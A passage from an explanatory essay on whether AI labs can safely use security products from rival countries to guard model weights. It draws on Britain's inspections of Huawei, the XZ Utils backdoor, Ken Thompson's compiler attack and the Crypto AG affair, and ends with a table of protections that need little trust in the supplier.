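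Let *q* be the yearly chance that the giver uses its product to break in, and *D* the damage that would do. With Δ*p* and *H* now measuring the lower risk of theft and the harm to the receiver, it should accept the product if

Δ*p* × *H* > *q* × *D*

Suppose a foreign product would lower the chance of theft by 4 percentage points, a theft would do 1,000 units of harm, and a break-in by the giver would do 800. The lab should accept the product if *q* is below 5 percent. But if a domestic product would provide 3 of those 4 points, the foreign one adds only 1 point and the limit falls to 1.25 percent. China has many security companies of its own, so its labs can be more selective about foreign products.

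Inspection is meant to lower *q*, while keeping the product away from the weights and the internet lowers *D*. If isolation cut the damage from 800 to 100, the lab could accept a 10 percent chance of a break-in even for that single extra point.

### What Britain learned by inspecting Huawei

Britain tried inspection for longer than almost any other country. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, near Oxford, where security-cleared staff examined the equipment it sold to British phone networks. Huawei paid for the centre, and from 2014 a board led by British cybersecurity officials reported on its work each year.

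The inspectors found many defects. The board's 2019 report described a base station whose software contained 70 full copies of the encryption library OpenSSL, in four versions. Old copies can contain known flaws, and it is easy to miss one of 70 when installing a fix. British officials attributed the defects to poor engineering rather than to the Chinese state.

Inspecting Huawei's code was useful for security but less reassuring about spying. A deliberate flaw can look just like a careless one, so messy code is a good place to hide one. The inspectors also struggled to confirm that the source code they had read was the code running in British networks. To check, they had to build the program from the source themselves and compare it with the one Huawei supplied, but Huawei's build process made the two hard to match. In 2019 the oversight board could offer only "limited assurance" that Britain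 could manage the risks in the long term.

In July 2020 Britain ordered phone companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. American sanctions had cut Huawei off from many of its usual chip suppliers. Britain had learned a lot about Huawei's existing products from a decade of inspections, but officials doubted that they could assess new ones built with replacement chips.

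An AI lab could do better with a small program that rarely changes and whose source code always compiles to the same file. Inspecting an AI chip would be far harder, because the inspector would have to compare billions of microscopic parts with the design.

### Open designs and neutral suppliers

A lab avoids part of this problem if it builds the product itself from a published design. Its engineers can remove anything they don't understand, and the designer has no update channel into the lab. But someone still has to read the design carefully. In 2024, a contributor who had spent more than two years gaining the trust of the open-source project XZ Utils put a backdoor into its compression software. The backdoor had reached some test versions of Linux when Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking half a second too long. He could investigate because the software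 was open, but he wasn't looking for a backdoor.

The tools that build software can be compromised too. Compilers turn source code into programs that a computer can run. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described one that secretly added a backdoor to other software. It also added the code for doing this to new versions of itself, so nothing suspicious appeared in any source code. Rival states could each build the same program with their own tools and investigate if the results differed.

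Crypto AG is a discouraging precedent for the seemingly simpler option of buying from a neutral country. This Swiss company sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments. In 2020 The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought it in 1970 and rigged its products. The Soviet Union and China were never customers, apparently because they already suspected its Western ties. Each rival is also likely to doubt any supplier that the other recommends.

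### Protections that don't require trust

| Protection | What the lab has to trust | Could a rival adopt it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Fewer people with access, and two-person approval** | Its own staff | Yes |
| **Encryption of stored weights with a public cipher** | Years of public testing and its own engineers | Yes |
| **A limit on outgoing data** | The device that enforces it | Yes, if the lab builds the device |
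| **An open-weight model that looks for flaws** | The model's advice | Yes, on an isolated machine, if staff check its suggestions |
| **Closed monitoring software** | The maker and every future update | Probably not |
| **Protection built into an AI chip** | The chip's maker | Only if it already relies on that maker |

A device that limits outgoing data is especially suitable for sharing with a rival because a lab can use two of them in a row. If an American device secretly let extra data through, a Chinese device behind it would still block that data. Monitoring software lacks this protection. Each program can read everything on the machine, so adding a second one creates another possible way to spy on the lab.

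Chips are a harder case because the answer depends on whose chips a lab already uses. A Chinese lab that runs its models on Nvidia hardware already trusts Nvidia with its weights, so turning on the chip's protected mode may help against gangs while adding little risk from Nvidia. A lab that has moved to Huawei chips to avoid American backdoors would have to rely on Nvidia again to get the same protection, so it would be more likely to ask Huawei to build an equivalent.
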